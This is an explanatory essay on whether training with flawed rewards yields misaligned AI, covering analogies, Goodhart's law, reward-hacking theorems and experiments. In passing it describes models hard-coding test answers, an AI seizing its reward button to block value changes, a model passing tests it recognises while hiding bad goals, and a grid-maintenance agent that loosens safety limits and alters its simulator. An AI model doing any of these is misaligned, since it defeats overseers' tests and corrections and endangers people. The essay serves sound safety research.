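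In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why such desires come first. Squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have had brains capable of storing nuts as part of a plan to survive and breed, so natural selection gave them an urge to hoard. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that training likewise strengthens whatever mechanism most easily produces useful behaviour, and may leave a model with many shallow urges. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that the book uses the peacock's tail to show how hard it would have been to predict the results of selection.

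The supplement's example from current AI is flattery. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots have acquired something like a basic urge to flatter, which can seriously harm a user who is close to psychosis. But they also say that training often rewarded flattery. The example is therefore mainly a case of rewarding the wrong thing, and is weak evidence that an accurate reward would also have failed.

### Learning within a lifetime

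Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he points out that our ancestors had no ice cream, so natural selection could not act against a liking for it. On Pope's account, evolution built brains with certain inborn rewards, and each brain then learned from its own experience. When someone eats ice cream, their brain produces a reward that makes them more likely to eat it again. The person learned to like ice cream by eating it, so nothing has carried over wrongly from one environment to another.

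If a training run corresponds to a person's lifetime, Pope's advice to developers is to stop rewarding AIs for bad actions. Evolution could not withhold the reward when a person ate ice cream, but a developer can do something like that with a model when it acts badly.

This mostly changes the explanation of the problem and does less to remove it. If inborn rewards favour ice cream over vegetables, they are misspecified, and sweet food is an example of a bad reward, not of a failure to learn from a good one. Developers can withhold a reward for a bad action only if the action occurs during training and they recognise it as bad. Hiding losses, as in the accounting example, would meet neither condition.

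Alex Turner (TurnTrout) also prefers human lifetimes to evolution as evidence. Human brains and AI models both seem to learn through many small adjustments based on prediction and reward, and there have been billions of human lifetimes. But Turner describes human values as failures of inner alignment too, because people come to care about things like their dogs and not mainly about the brain's reward signal. The lifetime comparison therefore supports the narrow claim of item 16 about as well as evolution does. It gives much less support to the idea that the resulting goals must be alien, since most people grow up with values that other people recognise. It is unclear how much this should reassure us about AI, which starts without a human brain's inborn rewards.

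Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI training differs from natural selection, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their supplement, they argue that the differences make matters worse. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes of data. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a genome, unlike a large model, is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, so genes that made people truly care about honesty were a compact way of making them look honest.

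Pope draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the difference. Natural selection could influence behaviour only through genes that affected how a brain learned, while developers train the whole model directly. Neither argument settles much by itself. A model that could store a guide to lying won't necessarily learn one in training, and direct control helps only with behaviour that developers can detect.

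### Selective breeding

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that natural selection is a relatively weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape training. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully continued the programme, he thinks the traits might plausibly last until abilities were very far beyond ours. He has also said that people could breed friendly, docile animals somewhat smarter than humans, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*.

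Nobody has bred an animal that clever, but breeding for temperament can work quickly. Researchers in Siberia have spent about six decades mating the calmest foxes in each generation. Scientific American's *Selective Breeding Molds Foxes into Pets* reports results within five or six generations and describes the animals as basically dogs.

Breeding weakens two steps of Yudkowsky's argument. In item 10, he argues that good behaviour has to survive one large jump from safe conditions to dangerous ones. A breeder can make that change in many small steps, and at each step can reject animals whose temperament has got worse. In item 21, he argues that contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. A breeder who keeps selecting for temperament supplies some of the missing correction. Evolution had no such breeder, so the example of contraception doesn't show how well these checks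 would work.

A breeder can select only for traits they can detect. A tiger's coat looks bright orange to people, but its prey have trouble telling orange from green, so tigers faced little pressure to become green. Developers who select for good behaviour could likewise leave bad goals untouched if those goals don't show in the behaviour they see. Breeding also has side effects, such as the breathing problems of pugs. And a capable AI, unlike a fox, might work out what it is being selected for and act accordingly.

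Christiano's comparison also holds only if AI ability rises slowly enough for the checks to keep up. Yudkowsky thinks fast gains are likely and would break many safeguards at about the same time. Christiano does not treat breeding as a guarantee, and he begins the same essay by agreeing that powerful AI has "a good chance" of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, took a middle position when speaking to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025. He accepts that there is some risk that good behaviour will fail to carry over when AIs first become able to take power, but he thinks researchers can make progress on the underlying problems now.

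### What reward does to a system

Yudkowsky's item 16 denies that a trained system will pursue its score. Turner defended a similar claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), published on his TurnTrout site, and drew a different lesson from it. Turner thinks people misunderstand reward when they treat it as the thing a trained system wants. Its actual job is to change the system, and it does so by strengthening whatever habits of thought came before it. The basic training step shows what Turner means:

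change in weights = step size × A × direction that makes the attempt more likely

The reward affects the model only through A, the credit for the attempt. Nothing in the formula gives the model a desire for reward.

Turner's example is an AI that puts trash in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the tidying, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Suppose the AI later works out what the button does and considers pressing it. If it cares about putting trash away, it can predict that pressing the button would make it care about button presses instead, and that less trash would end up in the bin. So it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason.

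Turner argues that training selects for whatever always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for high reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one, then training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Turner makes this argument in reply to the natural objection that systems selected for their high rewards must want reward.

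If Turner is right, an AI is less likely to seize control of its own reward signal. In a later follow-up, Turner accuses *AGI Ruin* of predicting disaster on the assumption that trained systems will seek reward. That seems a little unfair. *AGI Ruin* does describe an AI that kills to control its reward (item 18), but training worked perfectly on that AI, and *AGI Ruin* says not to expect that (item 16).

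Turner's account is less reassuring about what systems will want instead of reward. On this account, developers should ask which habits each reward strengthens, and these may be bad. In the sorting task, the credit reinforced cheating and honest work equally. Turner sees the main difficulty as the danger that training will instil undesired values. A note in the 2022 essay also reports Pope's observation that an AI might take control of the button to stop people from changing its values. Such an AI would have no interest in reward, but the result for its operators could be much the same as if it did.

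Turner acknowledges that the essay deals mainly with methods that directly reinforce a system's actions, such as the one DeepSeek used to train R1, and that an AI that searches possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward may well aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, cites an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

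Turner has fully withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, that reward-seeking was unlikely to become a system's main goal because a system would know nothing about reward at the start of training and would form other goals first. That premise is roughly true of a simple robot, but a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reward-seeking from the first step. The follow-up gives this as one of three reasons for thinking reward-seeking more likely than Turner did in 2022. Another is that models have read many descriptions of AIs that crave reward, and might imitate those AIs.

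Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that mainly seeks reward for its own sake. Coding models that hard-code test answers do not refute this, because a model could do that out of a learned habit of passing tests. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward" in its reasoning may be using a loose phrase for doing well, repeating something it has read, or treating reward as a means to some other end.

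### What evidence could settle

Two parts of the argument need no experiment. A score based on behaviour in training cannot tell apart two goals that lead to the same behaviour, and developers cannot learn from a disaster that kills them. The remaining claims are empirical, and observations could count for or against each of them.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate rewards often instil a different goal (item 16) | Systems that earn full reward in training and then skilfully pursue something else, like the game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level after researchers had moved its coin | Systems that pursue the intended goal in very unfamiliar situations, even when developers vary the details of training |
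| Developers cannot confirm what a system's goals are (item 17) | Interpretability tools that miss goals researchers have secretly planted in a model | Tools that find the planted goals and predict what the model will do in new situations |
| Abilities carry over further than alignment (item 21) | Models that handle new kinds of task well but abandon the aims they followed in training | Aims that carry over as well as abilities do through several large gains in ability |
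| Continued selection preserves good behaviour (Christiano) | Successive, more capable models that behave well in tests they cannot recognise | Bad behaviour that developers remove from view and later find in situations they had not checked |
| Ordinary training does not produce systems that mainly seek reward (Turner) | Models that usually choose to finish a task even when a rival option would earn more reward | A model that chooses reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tries to influence the reward signal itself |

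The 70% threshold comes from the prediction in Turner's follow-up. Turner also requires that nobody told the model to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so. Studies of reward-seeking in language models are directly relevant to this prediction, though researchers find it hard to distinguish a desire for reward from a habit that happens to earn it.

Item 10 is harder to test because it concerns systems so dangerous that researchers cannot safely observe them failing. Developers can check whether good behaviour survives each increase in ability, and a long run of successes would favour Christiano's view. This evidence would be weaker if the models could recognise the tests, since a capable AI with the wrong goal and a reason to hide it could then produce the same successes.

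## What mathematics shows about optimizing an imperfect reward

Most of the dispute so far has relied on thought experiments and analogies. Several researchers have addressed parts of it by proving theorems about what happens when a system optimizes a reward that differs from what people want. A valid proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but it does not show whether AI training meets them.

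### Four forms of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises their list. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the simplest with a basketball coach who picks players by height, though such a coach could run into all four.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal. If a coach picks players by height, the tallest candidate is probably good but seldom the best. In extremal Goodhart, the usual relationship between the measure and the goal breaks down at extreme values. Someone nearly nine feet tall may have trouble walking. In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. The coach could raise the team's measured height with thicker soles, but the team would play no better.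 In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure, as when candidates who know the coach's rule stuff their shoes.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton give an example of causal Goodhart from RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that their measured curves might not hold for models strong enough to manipulate the reward.

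### How much of a high score is real

The regressional form has a simple mathematical version. Let U be an output's proxy score, V its true value and X the error:

U = V + X

Suppose V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and the same variance. An output scores +4. Nothing distinguishes V from X except the label, so on average each contributes half of the score, and the expected true value is +2. With unequal variances, the expected value is:

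E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

The coach should therefore expect some disappointment but still pick the tallest candidate, because each extra point of score adds half a point of value on average. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it.

This reassuring result depends on the shape of the error. Under a normal distribution, very large errors are fantastically rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as with financial returns, where a single day can outweigh years. Suppose true value still follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. The table shows the average true value of the outputs that pass each threshold:

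| Proxy score above | Average true value with normal error | Average true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

An output can score above 20 because either its true value, V, or the error, X, is extraordinarily large. The chance that V alone exceeds 20 is less than one in 10⁸⁸, while the chance that X alone does is one in 8,000. Nearly every output above the threshold is therefore an ordinary output with a huge error. In the right-hand column, true value falls as the score rises. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), call this a strong Goodhart's law and the normal case a very weak one.

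*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for a score whose error is independent of the true value. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true value back to where it was without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without limit.

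They also examine a common safeguard in RLHF, a penalty like DeepSeek's for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. It is proportional to the KL divergence, which compares the probability P(x) that the new policy gives each output x with the old probability Q(x):

KL = sum over all outputs of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

When rewards are heavy-tailed, this penalty may not keep a model away from extreme outputs. Suppose the old model's scores have the 1/x³ tail, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy raises the share of such outputs to 1% and leaves the rest in their old proportions. Its average score rises by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. The old model scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Another policy could do so once in 100,000 attempts, which would also raise the average score by at least 10 points, but with a KL divergence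 of only about 0.0003. By shifting to rarer and rarer high-scoring outputs, a policy can achieve any average score with almost no KL divergence, while nearly everything it writes stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but the term means only that the trained model is no better than the one it started from. It cannot happen if the reward has an upper limit. The sorting tests give only 0 or 1, so they cannot produce an enormous error, but they still reward special-casing.

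Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails. One gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The researchers also searched for strange strings of tokens with very high scores, and found none that scored high enough to offset their KL penalty. These results are mildly good news, but they come from two fairly small models and a limited search.

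Optimization can also fail with light-tailed errors if the errors depend on the true value. Suppose a grader scores very good and very bad answers exactly but adds a random error, with standard deviation 2, to the scores of middling answers, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all of the very highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, so strong selection leaves the average true value no higher than about 1. Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, think errors in real reward models probably depend on true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

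### When a proxy can never mislead

Instead of asking how badly a proxy fails on average, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy cannot mislead at all. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies both of these conditions:

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's expected total reward. One such pair is enough, because training might then move from π′ to π, raising the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

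Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

That last condition matters because the proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random. One policy cleans only the attic, for a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten, for a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true value.

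Skalse and colleagues prove a result for every finite environment, over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions with any probabilities. A proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

The proof works because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Each frequency is multiplied by the reward for that action there, and the results are added up. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function is an arrow pointing towards higher scores. If two reward functions' arrows point in different directions, some small step raises one expected reward and lowers the other. A policy can take that step by slightly changing its action probabilities. The argument still holds for only the policies that score nearly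 as well as possible, or only those that hardly ever act at random, because those sets leave room for small steps in every direction.

The result changes for finite sets of policies, because there are gaps between the points. For any true reward, there is then an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, provided the points do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies this condition as a correction to the original theorem. The condition excludes sets of only two policies, since two points always lie on a line. With two policies, a non-trivial proxy can only agree with a true preference or reverse it.

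People often report the result inaccurately. The abstract of Skalse and colleagues' paper mentions trivial rewards but not equivalent ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, mentions only equivalent ones and leaves out finite sets. Finite sets are useful, though. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable over a set of two policies, the one that scores best on the proxy and a reference policy. That guarantee covers the comparison a developer may care about most, but not the policies training passes through on the way.

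Computers store weights with limited precision, so a real model technically also has a finite number of policies. This is of little practical help, because the unhackable proxy that the proof finds would be nearly identical to the true reward. The proof finds it by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie, which happens almost immediately when policies are extremely close together.

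The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because its definition of an unhackable proxy is so strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks two policies even slightly, or if it fails to reward a very good outcome that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. They stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. The theorem does rule out certifying an imperfect reward as safe for every possible policy, so any guarantee has to come from limits on the policies or on the optimization.

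### Leaving something out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied rewards that omit some of the things people care about. According to a summary by Skalse and colleagues, optimizing such a reward can make the true value arbitrarily low under certain assumptions. These are that each additional unit of a good adds less value, and that getting more of one good requires giving up increasing amounts of the others.

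Suppose an AI divides ten hours of a student's day between study and sleep. The true value is ln(study) + ln(sleep), where ln is the natural logarithm, but the developers reward only study.

| Study (hours) | Sleep (hours) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

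At first the reward and the true value rise together, because the student was studying too little. Then the AI keeps cutting sleep for smaller and smaller gains in study, and the true value falls without limit. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes the theorem as formalizing the intuition that a goal that omits some human preferences can be catastrophic when resources are fully used.

This comes close to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, but it also supports Katja Grace's objection to that claim. If the developers had given sleep half its proper weight, the AI would have chosen 6.7 hours of study and 3.3 of sleep. The true value would have been 3.10, not far below the maximum of 3.22. In this model the disaster comes from leaving sleep out entirely. The theorem also applies only if the goods compete for the same resources and the optimizer can drive the omitted good almost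 to zero. A chatbot that ignores its users' sleep is less able to do that than a system that runs their lives.

### What people's choices reveal

A developer who has left something out might try to recover it by watching what people do. But people make mistakes, so the observer has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong. Let R be a person's preferences and p their planner, meaning the way they turn preferences into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π:

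π = p(R)

Many combinations of p and R produce the same π. The raters who preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one might value correctness but overrate confidence by 2 points, or they might value confidence itself at 2 points. More ratings would not show which is true, because both explanations predict the same ratings.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't work either. Adding a few words to any description of the behaviour turns it into an explanation in which the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Adding a few different words turns it into one in which they always do the opposite of what they want. These absurd explanations are about as simple as any other, and usually simpler than the true one, which has to describe human error in detail.

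The result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people go wrong. People avoid this problem with one another by assuming a great deal, for instance that someone who swears after dropping a glass didn't mean to drop it. Developers can build in similar assumptions, but these assumptions then partly specify the values and cannot be confirmed from behaviour alone.

Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a related ambiguity between means and ends. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between clips of play, and an agent trained with it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. People had presumably preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key, and the reward model rewarded getting closer as an end in itself.

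Van Roy also presents a theorem showing that even a slight confusion of this sort can greatly worsen results. In an invented example, an agent waits 100 steps, loses 1 point by spending one step at a gate, and then reaches a treasure worth 20 points. Repeating the trip earns it about 0.19 points per step. Now suppose the reward function gives the gate +1 because the gate leads to treasure. The agent can then earn 1 point per step by standing at the gate forever, while the true result is −1 per step, the worst possible. Halving the weight on sleep did little harm because it changed the best plan only slightly, but here changing one reward by 2 points makes a completely different plan the best one.

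### The information a safe reward must carry

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses Yudkowsky's conclusion most directly. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe under almost any fixed reward that scores outcomes, unless that reward contains a prohibitive amount of information about what people want.

In the model, the designer's true reward gives each possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer writes a proxy for it before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is a consequentialist objective, meaning that it depends only on outcomes. Training an AI to imitate human actions uses a different kind of objective, one that depends on the actions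 themselves.

They define catastrophe using two reference points. One is the best result a policy can achieve, on average, without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot that is controlled by an untrained neural network and so falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is the average result when a highly capable agent optimizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something nobody recognises. They assume that the second result is typically far worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

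A more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. Suppose it is rewarded for keeping outages few and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent could loosen the limits to reduce outages and alter the simulator so the tests still pass, which would expose the grid to a catastrophic blackout. A designer who thought of this trick could forbid it, but the theorem is about how much the designer would have to specify to rule out all the others.

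It gives a lower limit on the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × D

D = T × log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))

T is the safety threshold. The number q is the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. The number a, called attainability, is the chance that a capable agent could produce a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.

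Suppose the threshold is 0.5, q is one in a million and a is one in a billion. Then:

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999999) ≈ 8.97 bits

information ≥ 1,000,000,000 × 8.97 bits ≈ 1.1 gigabytes

If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 20 bits. Being right only half the time takes somewhat less than half as many, which is roughly the 9 bits.

The factor of a billion arises because the designer has to do this before knowing which outcomes will be possible. Marklund and colleagues explain it with a simplified case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Each outcome also carries one of a billion labels, assigned at random, and only outcomes with one secret label turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer does not know the secret label, the proxy needs, for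 each possible label, a good chance of ranking a safe outcome first among the outcomes that carry it. Information about one label does not help with another, so the designer needs 9 bits for each of the billion labels.

Attainability therefore matters far more than the other quantities. Lowering q from one in a million to one in a trillion only about doubles the answer. Changing attainability has a much larger effect:

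| Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1.1 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in 10¹⁵ | 1.1 petabytes |

Nobody has measured attainability for a real task. For the coding agent, an outcome is a full record of its future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or billions of them. On those figures, the information would be impossible to obtain, whereas a gigabyte would fit on a memory card.

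### Whether outcomes are really independent

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about any other. But the values people place on different outcomes are often related. For example, someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version. They divide outcomes into groups and assume the agent can generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The formula is the same, except that a is now the attainability of a whole group. They then argue that generalization is unlikely to help much. If similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances, a group is no easier to attain than one of its members, and the factor of a billion remains. They leave other kinds of generalization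 to future work.

That argument seems weakest for broad groups. Suppose one group contains every outcome in which the agent shuts itself down and leaves the grid as it was. An agent could bring about some member of that group in almost any environment, though it could hardly ever bring about one exact record of events. If all the group's members were about equally good, attainability would be close to 1 and the minimum would fall from a gigabyte to about 9 bits. The resulting reward would be safe but useless. Still, the example shows that the size of the bound depends on how human values group outcomes, and the theorem takes that grouping as given.

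Yudkowsky's own claim that a finite program could reproduce all of a person's judgements about outcomes supports the same conclusion. A proxy never needs more information than a complete description of the true reward contains, so if that program took up 500 megabytes, 500 megabytes would be enough, however low attainability was. Independent rewards have no such compact description, because the only way to describe them is to list them.

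### Whether pretraining text could supply it

In the formula, any information that shapes the proxy counts, whether or not a designer typed it in. This includes the text a language model learns from before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens, at about four bytes each, are around 130 terabytes of text, more than 100,000 times the gigabyte in the worked example. Large models also have room for more than a gigabyte, since Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 800 gigabytes.

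This strengthens Matthew Barnett's argument that developers can use a language model's knowledge of human values as a value function. If attainability is around one in a billion, the amount of information is probably not the obstacle, but if it is one in 10¹⁵, even all of that text is too little.

Having enough information is necessary but not sufficient. The information also has to concern the right outcomes, and an extremely capable agent would find plans that nobody has written about. The theorem doesn't cover whether a model's judgement generalizes to those plans. The information must also be used in the reward. If a coding agent's reward is a count of outages, the knowledge in a model's weights doesn't improve that reward.

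### Limited optimization and learning during use

The bound applies to an agent that finds the very best policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result about weaker agents, which they call Goldilocks' law. They represent optimization pressure by a number λ. The agent chooses a mixture of policies that maximises:

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the uninformed policies

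When λ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy and performs like the harmless robot. As λ increases, it pursues the proxy harder. The theorem is that for any amount of information about the true reward, however small, there is some proxy and some value of λ with which the agent does better than it would with no information.

The proof uses a very poor proxy, made of a small fraction η of the true reward plus random noise. As pressure first rises from zero, the true value improves at the rate:

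η × (variance in true value among the best uninformed policies)

The noise is as likely to push the agent towards good policies as bad ones, so on average only the weak real signal has an effect. The rate is positive as long as some of those policies are better than others. In the study example, the AI likewise did good at first and harm only later.

Developers already limit optimization by penalizing drift or stopping early, and DeepSeek did both with R1. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy has a useful level of optimization, not how to find that level or how large the benefit is. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That is a good reason for caution, but they go further and treat a strong Goodhart effect as the plausible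 default. Kwa and colleagues' tests offer some evidence against heavy-tailed errors in current reward models, though not against errors that depend on true value.

The other remedy is to stop assuming that the objective is fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning what people want while it works. It could take corrections from people watching it, ask about outcomes it was unsure of, and learn more from its surroundings. Van Roy's lecture notes illustrate this with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold. A genie aware that it might have misunderstood could have asked whether he meant his food as well.

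In the example with a billion labels, if the agent already knows which label is attainable, the designer needs to supply 9 bits for that label only, instead of for each of the billion. People mostly instruct one another this way, by dealing with cases as they arise.

Marklund and colleagues propose this as a research direction and do not prove that it prevents catastrophe. For it to work, an agent has to recognise when it is uncertain, describe its plans truthfully, and put them to someone who can judge them. Its goal must also give it a reason to seek that judgment. Byrnes's objection to Silver and Sutton applies here, because an agent that already pursues a fixed goal may treat a correction as an obstacle. Learning during use would work best if the agent's goal from the start were to do whatever people turn out to want, but training may not instil that goal.

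### A revised definition of catastrophe

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reconsider what should count as a catastrophe. They say the definition in an early version of their March paper was problematic because it depended on what a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, which is not obvious and varies with the environment.

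The new definition also has two reference points. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, which they define precisely as the one with the shortest description as a computer program. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if:

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

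In a fully worked example set in a small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 7.5 has done some harm, like a robot that knocks over a vase. An agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of what people had, which is a catastrophe of degree 0.5.

The main illustration uses the building game Minecraft. A player has spent a long time building a city when an AI joins to help. If every block in the world were then replaced at random, the city would be gone, and almost certainly nothing else of value would replace it. The value of the resulting world is roughly the orthogonal value. It is much better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia of spiders might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. The distinction fits the usual worry about AI, which is that it may be indifferent to human wishes rather than malicious.

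The new definition has a weakness, because the shortest program depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that every common language gives a similar answer. The March bound still holds mathematically, since the inequality does not depend on what its terms are called. But its baseline for safety is the result of optimizing an unrelated goal, and the November paper does not prove a version that uses the orthogonal value instead.

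### From theorems to training

A real training run can reinforce only what the model tries, so it does not search all possible policies. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. In the KL example, a policy earned its extra reward from outputs that the original model produced once in a billion attempts, or once in 10¹⁸. A run of R1-Zero's size would probably never produce one unless earlier steps had made such outputs more common. Training often does work that way, with each improvement making a slightly stranger one likely enough to be tried, but none of these theorems describes that process.

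Kwa and colleagues similarly note that the policies in their proof exist, but that whether training produces them depends on how it proceeds. They think training is more likely to move the policy far from the original model, possibly with good results.

The theorems also assume that the final policy scores well on the proxy, or scores best. Yudkowsky and Turner both deny that training reliably produces a system that pursues its score. If they are right, a bad reward might do less damage than the bound implies, because no system would optimize it fully. A reward with all the necessary information might also fail to produce a safe system. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so the released model is not explicitly optimizing any reward. Some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues list as an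 open problem when frozen systems are safe.

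## Experiments in which the true objective is known

The theorems don't establish what ordinary training does with a flawed reward. To find out, researchers write two reward functions for the same task: a true reward that captures what they want and a flawed proxy. They train a system on the proxy and use the true reward only to measure its behavior. Because the designers wrote down what they intended beforehand, their intent is not in dispute if the proxy score rises while the true score falls.

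This design requires a task simple enough for someone to write the objective down, so most experiments use games, simulators, or a large model in place of human raters. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that even the "true" reward is an idealization. The experimenters choose it, and some of the results below depend on their choice.

### Nine flawed rewards

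In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest.

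| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | |
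| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

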